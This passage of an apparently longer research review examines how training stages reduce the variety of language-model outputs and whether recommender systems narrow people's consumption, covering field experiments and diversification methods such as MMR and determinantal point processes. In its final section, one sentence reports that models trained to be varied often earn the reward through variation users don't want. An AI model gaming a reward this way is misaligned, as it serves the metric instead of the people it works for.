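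This can be true even when overall variety falls sharply. Suppose a base model writes 16 very different stories, but only three are worth reading, while a trained model writes 16 readable stories with six distinct plots between them. The trained model's stories are more alike, but they give the reader six good plots instead of three. The result depends heavily on where the researcher sets the standard for quality, because a stricter one favours whichever model more reliably writes well. It also depends on who judges quality, since a judge with a typicality bias would reject some unusual stories that readers would have enjoyed.

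### How much of the loss comes from preference learning?

Of the stages in these models, only DPO trains the model on preferences. Khoriaty and colleagues provide a second set of measurements, for OLMo-2, an earlier model than Olmo 3. They sampled ten answers per request from each stage. They then fed the answers one after another to a separate base model and measured how hard the last one still was to predict, with a deduction for incoherent text. Repetitive answers make the last one easy to predict.

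On general requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 at the end of training. The next table shows both sets of results as shares of the total drop.

| Model and requests | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | 100% | 6% | −6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | 58% | 35% | 8% |
| OLMo-2, general requests | 76% | 22% | 2% |
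| OLMo-2, requests from a novelty benchmark | 63% | 32% | 5% |

On these figures, preference training directly accounts for between about a twentieth and a third of the loss, and SFT for most of the rest. The causes from earlier sections, such as pooled raters, a weak KL penalty and typicality bias, all act through comparisons or rewards. They can therefore explain the loss after SFT, but can't directly explain the larger loss that has already occurred by the end of SFT.

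Even the smaller share overstates the failure to value variety, because some of it will be the removal of wrong or badly written answers. Shypula and colleagues' result suggests that users may sometimes gain more than they lose. These figures also don't isolate the tastes of human raters. For example, the Instruct line's DPO data included pairs that a GPT model had judged.

However, DPO removed the most variety where SFT had left the most, so with broader SFT data, more of the loss might simply move to the preference stage. Also, none of these models went through InstructGPT's procedure, which fits a reward model to human comparisons. Kirk and colleagues, whose study is closer to that case, found a loss of variety beyond the loss from SFT.

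Preference learning may also cause part of the SFT loss indirectly. The GPT models that supplied examples for the Instruct line had already had preference training, and a model trained to imitate them will learn to write like them. InstructGPT's SFT examples, by contrast, came from people. Testing this would require training the same base model twice, once on examples written by many people and once on a chatbot's answers to the same prompts, and comparing the variety of the two models' outputs before any preference training.

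## Do recommender systems narrow what people consume?

A recommender picks from existing films and songs, so it can't lose variety in the way a language model does, but it can still leave most of a large catalogue unseen. Field experiments have had conflicting results on whether this happens, partly because they compare recommendations with different alternatives, such as a list of hits, an older algorithm or no recommendations. They also measure different kinds of narrowing.

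### Less variety for each person, or less difference between people

Individual diversity is the variety in what one person consumes. Aggregate diversity is the variety across a whole group, which researchers measure by how evenly the group spreads its consumption over the available items or by how much choices differ between people.

Suppose a service offers four kinds of podcast (comedy, sport, news and crime) and has four listeners.

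| What the listeners play | Kinds per person | Kinds across the group | Overlap between any two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plays a different kind | 1 | 4 | None |
| All play comedy and sport | 2 | 2 | Complete |
| All play all four kinds equally | 4 | 4 | Complete |

Suppose four people each play a different category, and a recommender persuades them all to play comedy and sport instead. Each person's variety doubles from one category to two, while the group's halves from four to two. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) explains that this can happen because recommenders can lead each person to new products but often lead everyone to the same ones. Customers can then truthfully report that recommendations help them discover things, even as sales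 concentrate on a few hits.

Recommendations can also make each person's listening less varied while making the group's more varied. This happens if four people who all play comedy and sport start playing only their favourite kind because it is recommended to them, and each has a different favourite. When everyone plays all four kinds equally, the group uses the whole catalogue evenly even though its members all play the same things.

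### How a recommender learns from its own choices

Suppose a viewer likes cooking and travel videos equally. On Monday, the recommender happens to put cooking videos at the top of the page. The viewer clicks on several, because people tend to click on what they see first. The recommender trains on those clicks and gives cooking videos higher scores, so on Tuesday it shows more of them and collects more cooking clicks. Travel videos get few clicks because few of them appear. After a month, the viewer still likes both equally, but their click history looks like that of someone who prefers cooking.

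Click counts depend on what viewers are shown as well as what they prefer. Suppose a viewer is shown 20 cooking videos and clicks on ten, and is shown two travel videos and clicks on one. The click rate is 50% for both, but a model that counts only clicks would estimate a ten-to-one preference for cooking. Correcting for the number of showings helps, but two showings are still very little evidence of how much the viewer likes travel videos.

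Testing the model on held-back clicks can miss the problem, because those clicks came from the same pages as the training clicks. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that such a test favours recommenders that resemble the one that produced the data.

They studied the feedback loop by simulating communities of 100 users. Ten new items arrived in each round, and every user chose exactly one item, the one with the highest value of

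appeal of the item to the user × (position in the list)^(−0.8)

An item in tenth place has to be more than six times as appealing as the item in first place to be clicked instead.

Several other assumptions affect the results. Users have different tastes, some much more common than others, and they enjoy an item more when its attributes better match their tastes. Tastes, attributes and enjoyment stay essentially fixed. Before choosing an item, users know on average 98% of its value to them. They never consume the same item twice, and new items appear among the recommended ones to represent things people find elsewhere.

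Chaney and colleagues tested four common types of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to users, one used users' social connections, and one inferred hidden tastes from who had chosen what. For comparison, they also simulated random recommendations and ideal ones based on users' true enjoyment. The first ten rounds had no recommender. In each of the remaining 90, each system retrained on all the choices made so far.

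To measure convergence, they paired each user with the user whom the recommender treated as most similar, and calculated

overlap = items that both consumed / items that either consumed

If two people have each watched ten films, and five are the same, their overlap is five of the 15 films they watched between them, or a third. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders raised overlap above its level under ideal recommendations, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. When the recommenders were trained only once, the excess was slight and then faded, which suggests that retraining on their own results was the main cause. The losses were uneven, and users who got less enjoyment also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour.

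This simulation is evidence that recommenders make people's consumption more alike, but not that they reduce the variety each person consumes. Every user consumed one new item per round under every recommender, and the overlap measure doesn't capture whether one user's items resembled each other. Users also couldn't tire of a genre, because their enjoyment of one item didn't depend on the others. Chaney and colleagues expect the harm would be greater if it did. But the simulated users already knew almost exactly what they would like, so they had little to learn from a recommender, and the simulation may understate the benefits.

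*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a newer simulation based on retail and music data, tracks individual diversity. At the end of the simulation, people who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. But when reliance was held constant, each person's consumption became less varied over time, for every recommender and in both datasets. These results are compatible. If heavy users went from 12 genres to 10 while light users went from 9 to 8, heavy users would still have more varied consumption at the end, although both groups had narrowed.

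### Experiments with real customers

A simulation can show that a feedback loop could narrow consumption, but whether it does depends on how people respond. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) reports a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer, with about 1.14 million visitors and 82,290 products. One group saw products that other people had viewed along with the current item, another saw products that people had bought along with it, and a control group saw no recommendations.

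Both panels concentrated sales on fewer kinds of product. Among shoppers who saw the purchase-based panel, the top subcategory made up 5.6% of sales, compared with 2.2% in the control group, and the top five made up 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. Yet these shoppers' purchases also combined more kinds of product. Each of the top five subcategories shared buyers with an average of 52 others, compared with 36 in the control group. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that people explored more, but in the same directions, much like the listeners who all took up comedy and sport.

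One study found no clear narrowing for individuals, but its data was unlikely to reveal any, because only about 1.5% of visitors bought anything and most of those bought a single item. Less popular products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained more, so the market share of the less popular ones fell.

Holtz and colleagues found the opposite pattern at Spotify. Their experiment covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, each user saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the home screen. The control group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same age group, gender and country. For the other group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details.

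Personalisation raised the number of podcast streams per user by 29%. Among people who played at least one podcast, it lowered the variety of categories they played, measured by entropy, by 11.5%. Differences between listeners increased by 6%, so people moved away from shared hits and towards separate interests.

The groups of listeners weren't strictly comparable, because personalisation also led 36% more people to try a podcast. So Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found a similar fall of 11.3%. But average entropy across all users rose by 21%, because someone who plays no podcasts has an entropy of zero. Whether the recommendations narrowed individual listening therefore depends on whether going from no podcasts to a few counts as an increase in diversity.

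The measure of variety was also fairly crude. Spotify had 13 podcast categories, and a podcast could belong to several, so one episode of a show tagged as comedy, educational, family and stories would count as more varied than three episodes of different shows tagged only as comedy. Holtz and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall in variety came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags. This could matter a lot, because people who listened only because of the personalised shelf played about 1.5 podcasts each.

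The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, which suggests that two weeks of personalised recommendations didn't change people's tastes much. But the experiment didn't test the feedback loop, because the recommendations stayed the same throughout and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user played or followed a podcast.

Much more recent evidence comes from Netflix, where recommendations account for about 80% of viewing. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analyse an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the experiment, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it.

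The improvements spread viewing more widely. The chance that two randomly chosen plays were of the same title fell by 1.2%. Viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, and changed little for the least popular half. Subscribers also watched 1.2% more distinct titles on average, while their total plays, counting each episode separately, rose by only 0.6%, so they watched slightly more titles per play as well as watching more overall.

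Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests hits when it has too little data to identify who would enjoy a less famous title. Better algorithms learn more from the same data, so they can find viewers for a moderately popular film, but the most obscure titles still have too few viewers for this to work. None of the changes during the experiment was meant to promote less popular titles, so the wider spread seems to be a by-product of better predictions.

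All the researchers worked for Netflix, and their measures don't show whether people's viewing became more varied. Someone who watches 12 crime dramas in a month instead of 10 has watched more distinct titles, but may not have watched a wider variety. It's also unclear whether the extra titles were better or worse than the rest. Subscribers watched more titles for at least 30 minutes, but the share of titles they watched for that long fell slightly, perhaps because they were trying things they would otherwise have skipped.

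| Experiment | What recommendations replaced | Variety for one person | Consumption across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, 2013 | No recommendations | No clear change | More concentrated |
| Spotify podcasts, 2019 | Popular podcasts | Fewer categories among listeners | More different |
| Netflix, 2025 | An older version of the recommender | Slightly more titles | Less concentrated |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare personalised recommendations with. People shown a list of hits already choose similar things, so personalisation can easily make their choices more different. Shoppers browsing on their own start out with more varied purchases, and a panel based on other people's shopping can make those purchases more alike. The Netflix experiment can't show what subscribers would watch without recommendations, because both groups had them.

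### Chosen songs and programmed songs

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, examined how more than 100 million people listened to music in July 2019. They separated the songs each person chose, for example by searching or playing a saved collection, from those that came from programmed sources such as personalised playlists and radio. They used embeddings to measure how similar the songs in each group were. This method treats two Beatles songs as more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant, which a count of categories does not do.

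For the vast majority of people, the songs they chose themselves were more varied than the songs they heard from programmed sources. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted away from programmed sources, compared with people whose listening became narrower.

These results don't show that algorithms cause narrow listening. People may put on a radio station when they want more of the same and search for something when they want a change. The programmed sources also included charts and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors, so the comparison isn't purely between listeners' choices and algorithms' choices.

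Compared with listeners aged 18 to 24, those aged 45 and over tended to choose a narrower range of songs themselves but to hear a wider range from programmed sources. A recommender could therefore add variety for someone who has mostly stopped looking for new music.

### Benefits that clicks can miss

Listening to more varied music was strongly associated with staying on Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, the share who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the overall average for the narrowest listeners and five points above it for the most varied. Among highly active subscribers, it was three points above average for the narrowest listeners and seven points below for the most varied. Among the most active users of the free service, the rate of switching to a paid subscription was 35 points higher for the most varied listeners than for the narrowest.

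Anderson and colleagues compared people who played similar numbers of songs, so the amount people listened doesn't fully explain these differences. But devoted music fans may both listen widely and keep paying, and recommending varied songs to other people might not keep them subscribed. Establishing cause would require an experiment that made some people's listening more varied and followed them long enough to see who left.

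If variety helps keep subscribers, a system trained on clicks could easily miss the benefit. Suppose a service tests two recommenders. One shows familiar videos, gets 100 plays a month from each subscriber and loses 5% of subscribers a month. The other mixes in unfamiliar videos, gets 95 plays and loses 4%.

| | Familiar videos | With unfamiliar videos |
|---|---|---|
| Plays per month | 100 | 95 |
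| Average length of subscription | 20 months | 25 months |
| Plays over the whole subscription | 2,000 | 2,375 |
| Expected cancellations in two weeks, per 1,000 subscribers | About 25 | About 20 |

The second recommender gets 19% more plays in the long run. But in a two-week test with 1,000 subscribers in each group, its plays would be 5% lower, and a difference of five cancellations could easily be due to chance. Even in a longer test, it would be hard to work out which of the thousands of recommendations since January had led someone to cancel in June.

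Subscribers may leave without complaining. Kumar and Schrater (2016), in *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering*, argue that boredom is less visible than anger or excitement, so a bored user may give the recommender no usable feedback. Interviews could supply some of the missing feedback. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users and ten practitioners about recommendations on Chinese platforms that sell local services such as meals and travel. They treat diversity and novelty, along with accuracy, as parts of recommendation quality, and note earlier findings that high scores on developers' metrics don't guarantee that users will see the recommendations as better.

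Companies don't necessarily optimise for clicks alone. According to Aridor and colleagues, Netflix uses signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for whether members will stay. How well this works depends on whether those signals reflect members' boredom before it leads them to cancel.

A second possible benefit of showing unfamiliar items is exploration, in which the recommender learns from users' responses. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found evidence of this benefit in a campaign to discourage late-night viewing on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform made short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to bed, and boosted these videos in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users.

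The boost stopped for each user after one reminder appeared. In a sample of 200,000 people, about 18% of those in the campaign group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterward.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to collect evidence that they liked it. These users' responses to the reminders provided that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity videos. This feedback may also explain why the increase lasted while the effects at Spotify faded, since Spotify's podcast recommendations didn't adapt to what people played.

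People who use a feed more don't necessarily enjoy it more, especially if they are using it at three in the morning after a reminder to sleep. Exploration may not increase variety either, because a feed has limited space. Luo and colleagues' model predicts that celebrity videos may displace less related ones. The campaign may have replaced one narrow selection with another that held people's attention better.

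### Repetition without a recommender

People also return to the same things when nobody recommends anything. Kumar and Schrater describe listeners who return to a small set of songs over days and weeks, gradually dropping old ones and adding new ones. This fits the laboratory finding that people can enjoy a favourite more than a mixture when there are pauses between plays.

Some people have consistently narrow tastes. Listeners' variety scores in July 2018 had a correlation of 0.56 with their scores a year later, adjusted for how much they listened. Narrow listeners also responded better than varied listeners to recommendations for similar songs. In a one-week experiment on 540,000 users of Spotify's free service, Anderson and colleagues varied how the service ranked songs in playlists devoted to particular decades. Ranking songs by similarity to a person's usual music, instead of by popularity,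 increased plays by 26% for narrow listeners and 10% for varied ones. It also increased skips by 3% for narrow listeners and 5% for varied ones.

Digital services can broaden listening too. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people listened to more music, and more varied music, after they took up streaming. With or without a recommender, it is easier to try something new with 50 million songs available than with a shelf of 30 albums.

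A fair test of a recommender therefore needs to compare what people choose when using it with what the same people would have chosen without it, not with the choices of an imagined listener who is always exploring. Even then, someone who plays the same 40 songs every month may be content, or may not have heard anything else they would like. Their listening history would look the same either way, so the service could find out which is true only by occasionally playing them something different.

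## How can a recommender take account of variety?

A service can add variety without retraining the model that scores its items, by changing how it turns the scores into a list. A list sorted by score alone is often repetitive. *CAViaR* (2023), a paper on Facebook's video feed, reports that models trained to predict engagement tend to rank very similar videos at the top. Deciding how much variety to add is harder. The developer can set the amount directly, or base it on the mix of things a person chose in the past, uncertainty about what they want now, or an estimate of how quickly they get bored.

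### Penalising similar items

Search engines had this problem before recommenders did, because the top results for a query often repeated each other. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method called maximal marginal relevance, which builds the list one document at a time. The most relevant document goes first. At each later step, the program adds the document D with the highest value of

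λ × (relevance of D) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of D to the most similar document already chosen)

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the program sorts by relevance alone, and at 0 it looks only for documents unlike those already on the list.

A recommender can use its predicted scores in place of relevance. Suppose a cooking site has put a lasagne recipe first and has two candidates for second place. One is another lasagne, with a score of 1 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first. The other is a dal, with a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.1.

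| λ | Value of the second lasagne | Value of the dal | Recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Lasagne |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.71 | Lasagne |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Dal |
| 0.3 | −0.33 | 0.17 | Dal |

The choice switches when λ falls below 0.8, but the method doesn't determine which value of λ to use. Carbonell and Goldstein wanted users to set it themselves, starting at about 0.3 to survey a topic and then moving to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most useful part. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose the new method for a search task, though participants preferred plain relevance ranking for looking at closely related documents. The pilot was too small to prove much, but the same person plausibly wants more variety at one stage of a search than at another, and a recommender with a fixed λ can't adjust for that.

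The formula also considers only the most similar item already on the list. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) criticises methods that compare items two at a time for ignoring how the items relate as a group. Suppose a page already shows a sports podcast and a comedy podcast. A comedy show about sport has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them, while a podcast on sports medicine has a similarity of 0.7 to the sports podcast and none to the comedy. The formula gives both candidates the same penalty, although the comedy show about sport adds much less to the page.

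### Scoring the whole list

A determinantal point process avoids this problem by giving a probability to every possible set of items. The developer first fills in a table L with a row and a column for each item. The entry for item i with itself is qᵢ², where qᵢ is the item's quality, usually its predicted score. The entry for two different items is qᵢqⱼsᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is their similarity. The probability of a set Y is then proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that covers those items:

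P(Y) ∝ det(L_Y)

The determinant has a geometric meaning. Picture each item as an arrow, with longer arrows for better items and similar directions for similar items. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, so it is large when the items are both good and different. For two items it is

q₁² × q₂² − (q₁q₂s)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²)

Two lasagnes, each of quality 1, with a similarity of 0.9 have a determinant of 0.19. Replacing one with a dal of quality 0.8 that has a similarity of 0.1 to the remaining lasagne raises the determinant to 0.63, so the mixed pair is more than three times as probable as the two lasagnes. Exact duplicates have a determinant of zero, so they never appear together.

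The method also distinguishes the two podcasts. If every podcast has a quality of 1, adding the comedy show about sport gives a determinant of 0.02 (1 − 0.49 − 0.49), while adding sports medicine gives 0.51 (1 − 0.49).

In this basic form, the formula favours variety so strongly that the dal would still beat the second lasagne if the dal's quality were only 0.44. Developers therefore often add a setting that controls the balance between quality and difference, which means they again face the problem of choosing λ. *Personalized Re-ranking for Improving Diversity in Live Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a system with such a setting. Finding the exact best set of items is impractical for a large catalogue, so that system uses a fast approximation that adds one item at a time.

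Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, trained such a model on examples of users' preferences and tested it on YouTube's live homepage. They report that it substantially increased engagement in both the short and the long term. The long-term increase is more informative, since a brief test can miss people who get bored and leave. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, used the same mathematics to diversify search results and recommendations, including by skin tone, and found that measures of usefulness stayed level or improved.

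A French experiment had much worse results. The pass Culture is a government scheme that gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, concerts and other activities, partly to broaden their tastes. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day test of three versions of the scheme's recommender on about 400,000 users. The two new versions selected up to 60 varied items from the 1,000 that best matched each user. The researchers scored how new each recommendation was to the user, out of 6.5 points, including 2.5 for a new category and 2 for a new type of venue.

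| Recommender | Average novelty points | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 3.13 | 0.54% |
| Determinantal, with personal quality scores | 3.51 | 0.34% |
| Determinantal, with equal quality for all items | 3.59 | 0.29% |

With personal quality scores, novelty rose by 12% but clicks fell by 37%. The novelty points measure only what users saw, so the gain may not justify the lost clicks, even in a scheme meant to broaden tastes. Multiplying the click rate by the novelty points suggests that users clicked on about 30% less novelty than before, unless unfamiliar items attracted more than their share of the clicks.

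How Ibrahim and colleagues set up the method may explain much of the difference from YouTube. The personal quality scores had little influence, since removing them reduced clicks only slightly further, and the researchers plan to give quality more weight. They also described each item with a vector of 64 numbers and then asked for 60 items at once. Sixty such vectors can be well spread only if they point in nearly every available direction, which probably pushed the selection away from what each user liked. They measured similarity by applying a general language model to titles and descriptions, whereas YouTube's model learned from users.

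The French system may have had one advantage that ten days were too short to measure. It drew each set at random, so users saw new recommendations when they refreshed the page, and their responses could show the service more about their tastes. YouTube's method, by contrast, always builds the same first list for a new user, according to Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Matching the mix of past tastes

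In 2018, Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix, proposed that a list of recommendations should reflect the proportions of a person's past choices, which he called calibration. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) describes his example of someone who watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. If a typical romance scores slightly higher than a typical action film, sorting by score may fill the page with romances. A calibrated page of ten films would have seven romances and three action films.

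One way to measure how far a list departs from this standard is the KL divergence between the two mixes:

mismatch = the sum over genres of (past share) × ln(past share / share of the list)

A list of seven romances and three action films has a mismatch of zero, and a list of nine romances and one action film has a mismatch of 0.15. A list with no action films has an infinite mismatch, so a practical version has to assign missing genres a very small share. The service can then subtract a multiple of the mismatch from the list's total score.

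Calibration adapts to each person but can't introduce a genre they have never watched, so someone who watches only romances gets only romances. That works well if the viewer is content, but if the service never showed them anything else, calibration preserves the narrowing caused by the recommender's earlier choices. Seven nearly identical romances also satisfy it as well as seven very different ones.

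### Variety from uncertainty

All these methods treat variety as something to add to accuracy, or to trade against it. Peng and colleagues argue that much of this trade-off comes from measuring accuracy badly. The usual measure counts how many of the recommended items a user would like. But someone choosing a film for the evening will watch only one, so the list should be judged by its best film.

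Suppose the viewer in Steck's example has a 70% chance of wanting a romance tonight and a 30% chance of wanting an action film. Films of the wrong genre are worth nothing. The values of films of the right genre follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 point, so most are ordinary and a few are much better. The service can't tell in advance which ones the viewer will love. If the list has ten places, the expected values are as follows.

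| Films on the list | Total value of all ten | Value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romances | 7.0 | 2.050 |
| 7 romances, 3 action films | 5.8 | 2.365 |
| 5 romances, 5 action films | 5.0 | 2.283 |

The usual measure scores ten romances highest, because each one adds 0.7 to the total and each action film adds only 0.3. But for a viewer who will watch one film, the best list is seven romances and three action films, because a tenth romance hardly improves on the best of the other nine, while the first few action films make it less likely that the viewer finds nothing good to watch. This is also the calibrated list, although the calculation doesn't reward calibration or variety.

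Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal mix depends on how much films of the same genre differ in value. If genre t is what the viewer wants with probability pₜ, then on a long list its share approaches

pₜ^γ / (the sum of p^γ over all genres)

where γ depends on the distribution of values.

| How the values of films in the right genre vary | γ | Romance and action shares |
|---|---|---|
| Each film either satisfies or doesn't, with equal chances | 0 | 50/50 |
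| Evenly spread between zero and a maximum | 1/2 | 60/40 |
| Exponential | 1 | 70/30 |
| A few films are vastly better than the rest (Pareto, with α = 2) | 2 | 84/16 |

When there is a limit to how good a film can be, a few romances are enough to include one close to that limit, so the remaining places are better given to action films. But when a rare film can be vastly better than the others, it is worth continuing to search among romances.

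A mixed list can still be best when the viewer watches more than one film. With evenly spread values and a list of 100, the ideal share of romances stays within three percentage points of 60% even if the viewer watches as many as 36 films. But if the viewer watches everything on the list, a list of only romances is best again, because the model assumes that people don't tire of a genre.

The model sometimes gives more space to the less popular type of item. Shops sell more milk than ice cream, but they stock many more kinds of ice cream. Suppose each kind of milk satisfies 90% of the people who want milk, and each kind of ice cream satisfies only 20% of the people who want ice cream. On a long enough shelf, Peng and colleagues' formula gives each type a share proportional to 1/ln(1/(1 − q)), where q is the chance that one item satisfies someone who wants that type. So there should be about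 ten kinds of ice cream for every kind of milk, however many more shoppers want milk.

This approach has a clear advantage over a separate diversity term, because the amount of variety follows from quantities that a service can try to estimate instead of from an arbitrary λ. But the variety is only a hedge against uncertainty about what the viewer will want. If the service knew that the viewer wanted a romance tonight, it would offer only romances, even if they had watched one every night that week. Peng and colleagues say that they leave out any liking for variety itself, and that this makes their result stronger, because varied lists turn out to be best even without it.

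Accuracy and variety can also improve together simply because an existing recommender is poor at both. *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems* (2008) combined an accuracy-focused method with one that favors novel items. On three datasets, the right combination improved both accuracy and variety, even when accuracy was measured in the usual way, by hiding some of people's known opinions and checking whether the algorithm could recover them.

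### Planning around boredom

Hedging is no help to a radio station, which plays one song after another and gives the listener no list to choose from. For such a service, Leqi and colleagues' rebounding bandits represent boredom directly. In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only the reward from the option it picked. Here each option k also has a satiation level s, which changes according to

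sₖ today = γₖ × (sₖ yesterday + 1 if the service chose k yesterday) + random noise

reward from k today = bₖ − λₖ × (sₖ today)

The base reward b is how much the person enjoys the option before any satiation, γ is the share of satiation that lasts from one day to the next, and λ is how much satiation reduces enjoyment. This λ is unrelated to the one in maximal marginal relevance. Satiation fades gradually, as leftover caffeine does in McAlister's model of soft drinks.

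Without noise, a song with b = 10, γ = 0.5 and λ = 4 gives 10, 8, 7 and then 6.5 points when it is played every day, and the reward eventually settles at 6. If the song is rested for a day after its first play, the second play gives 9 points. A station that rotates through three such songs gets about 9.4 points a day in the long run.

Leqi and colleagues' proof that rotation is best for equally good and equally tiring options assumes no noise. In that case the station doesn't need to know b, γ or λ, since it can play the song it has gone longest without playing.

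When the options differ, a service has to plan ahead, which quickly becomes impractical. With ten dishes, a meal service has 10²⁸ possible menus for the next 28 days. Leqi and colleagues suggest planning in shorter blocks of w days, which reduces the problem to four searches through ten million menus if w is a week. Over T days, this loses at most

λγ(1 − γ^(T−w)) / (1 − γ)² × (T/w, rounded up)

compared with the best possible plan, where λ and γ are the largest values for any dish. With the song's values, the limit is 32 points over four weeks. The true loss is probably much smaller, as this is a worst case.

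A service also has to learn how quickly each person tires of each option. Leqi and colleagues' algorithm does this by choosing each option several times in a row, estimating b, γ and λ from the results, and then planning. The repetition needed for these estimates bores people. The model tracks satiation separately for each option, so it doesn't account for people tiring of near-duplicates unless the options are whole genres.

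Kumar and Schrater model how listeners change tastes without estimating satiation. They identify "tastes" in listening histories by grouping songs that people play close together in time, using a method for finding topics in collections of documents. A learning program then works out when each listener tends to stay with their current taste and when they tend to move to another. This can capture the habits of someone who plays jazz for a week and then drops it, but the program learns from changes that listeners make themselves, which may come only after they are already bored.

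### Do ratings stay fixed?

The team that developed rebounding bandits later tested whether people's ratings depend on what they have just seen. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, had people read 50 newspaper comics online, ten from each of five series, and rate each from 1 to 9. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, while another group of 38 saw all ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if enjoyment didn't depend on order, their average ratings should have been about the same.

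| Series | Rotation minus blocks, everyone | Light readers | Daily readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | 0.13 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Political, conservative | 0.45 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| Political, liberal | 0.57 | 1.48 | −0.66 |

All five series had higher average ratings with rotation, and the difference was statistically significant for three. People who didn't read comics every day rated the rotation higher, while daily readers rated the blocks higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that light readers may still be exploring what they like, or that the two kinds of reader may tire at different rates.

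The split between light and daily readers is interesting but weakly supported. Only 33 participants read comics daily, 17 in one group and 16 in the other. The two groups' ratings differed in the same direction and by similar amounts for all five series, but this would also happen if the group that saw blocks included a few more people who tend to rate generously. The confidence intervals don't rule this out, because Liu and colleagues calculated them as if one person's ratings were independent of each other. A better test would have the same people read some comics in rotation and others in blocks.

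The study still gives a reason to doubt that people's ratings stay fixed, even over half an hour. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, since few people read 50 comics in one sitting. Liu and colleagues also accept that general boredom with the task may have affected the results.

### Too much novelty, or the wrong kind

If people differ this much, a service that adds the same amount of variety for everyone will annoy some of them. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, use the term "exploration saturation" for the point where more unfamiliar or varied recommendations stop helping a user. They looked for it in two public datasets, one of film ratings and one of music listening. They ran four standard recommenders, grouped the recommended lists by how varied they were, and checked how often the lists in each group contained the item the person chose next.

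More varied lists often did no better and sometimes did worse. For one recommender on the music data, the hit rate fell steadily as variety rose. People with short histories seemed to reach saturation earliest. Ayiku and colleagues conclude that services should adjust the amount of novelty for each user.

That advice is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that novelty made anyone less satisfied. Nobody in the data saw these lists, so a "hit" means only that the recommender predicted what the person chose anyway. An unfamiliar film that they would have loved counts as a miss. The method also favours early saturation, because it sets each person's saturation point at the first step up in variety where the hit rate fails to rise. If variety had no effect and hit rates fluctuated at random, about half of all users would appear saturated at the first step. For someone with a short history,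 the hit rate may well be zero before and after that step, which also counts as saturation.

The drop in clicks at pass Culture is better evidence that recommendations can be too varied, because real users saw them. But the problem may have been the kind of variety rather than the amount. Wilhelm and colleagues warn that a model can easily make recommendations seem worse if its definition of diversity doesn't match what users perceive as different. For example, a program that compares descriptions might treat two volumes of the same manga as quite different because their plots have little in common, and a serious play and its parody as near-duplicates. It would then keep both volumes but drop the play or the parody, and giving variety more weight would make the page worse.

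Learning similarity from behaviour, as Kumar and Schrater do, should come closer to what users notice. But people may play two songs together because they sound alike, because they contrast well, or because a recommender put them on the same playlist. In the last case, the learned similarity would reflect the recommender's own earlier choices.

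## Which corrections restore variety in language models, and at what cost?

A chatbot can write several answers to one request, so a developer can compare the answers with each other as well as score each one. Methods based on this idea can make a model's answers much more varied, sometimes with no measured loss of quality. Asking the model for a list achieves much of this gain without any training. Training methods can go further, but when they reward variety, models often get the reward by varying their answers in ways users wouldn't want.

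### Choosing different training pairs

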